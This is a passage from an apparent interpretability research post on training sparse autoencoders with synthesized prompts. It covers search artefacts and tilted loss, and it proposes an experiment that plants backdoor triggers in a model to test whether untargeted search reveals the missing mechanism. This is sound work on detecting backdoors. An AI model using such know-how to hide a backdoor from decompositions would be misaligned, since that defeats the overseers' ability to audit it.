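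A decomposition can still assign a rare mechanism to the wrong components even if the mechanism is active somewhere in the training data. If weakening the mechanism changes the output by 10 nats on one token in a million, the average penalty is 0.00001 nats. An error of 0.1 nats on 1% of tokens adds a hundred times as much to the average. Giving the rare mechanism its own component therefore does little to reduce the average penalty, and training may leave the mechanism's weights spread over components that do other work.

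Vigouroux and Sharkey's two-stream method could use synthesized prompts as its targeted stream, alongside a second stream of ordinary text. If the prompts all came from a single search, the method would probably merge pieces that always act together, as it did with the CSS code.

### Learning the artefacts of the search

An SAE trained on synthesized text may learn features that reflect the search that produced the text instead of the network's ordinary computation. Simple probes can distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones, so the activations contain a direction that separates them. If optimized prompts make up a noticeable share of the training data, an SAE can lower its loss by using a feature to represent that direction. Combinations of unrelated features that jointly activate a unit through interference would also recur in the data, and the SAE could learn a single feature for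 such a combination.

A tilted loss would probably make this worse. The gibberish that GCG produces is likely to have the highest reconstruction error in a batch, so a large tilt would focus much of the training on it.

Natural-looking data carries a milder form of the same risk. In the physics experiment, repeated passes over the seed papers improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions. The researchers think the SAE had fitted the papers' format. They could detect this only because they had a second physics test set in a different format.

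A new feature learned from synthesized text needs a comparable test. It should activate on natural passages or newly written sentences about the same concept, and it should stay inactive on prompts optimized for unrelated targets. A feature that activates on most optimized prompts and on no ordinary text probably reflects the search process. A password detector would also be inactive on ordinary text, but it would not activate on prompts optimized for other targets.

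### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published a test in which someone searches for new inputs without targeting a known feature, trains a decomposition on them, and checks whether it contains a mechanism that the earlier decomposition lacked. Planted backdoors would make this test possible because the researcher would know which mechanism was missing. The researcher would train an SAE on data without the trigger, run a search that has no information about the trigger, and train a new SAE on that data plus the search's outputs.

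The comparison needs at least two controls with the same number of training tokens, one with extra ordinary text and one with synthesized text that has no target. The second control matters because untargeted synthetic text also raised coverage somewhat in the Qwen-Scope experiment. The new SAE succeeds if it contains a feature that responds to the trigger but not to near-matches, and it should keep most of the old SAE's features on ordinary text. The experiment should also record whether the search ever produced the trigger. If it did not, the search failed. If it did and the new SAE still lacks the feature, the likely causes are too few or too similar examples, or too few features in the SAE.
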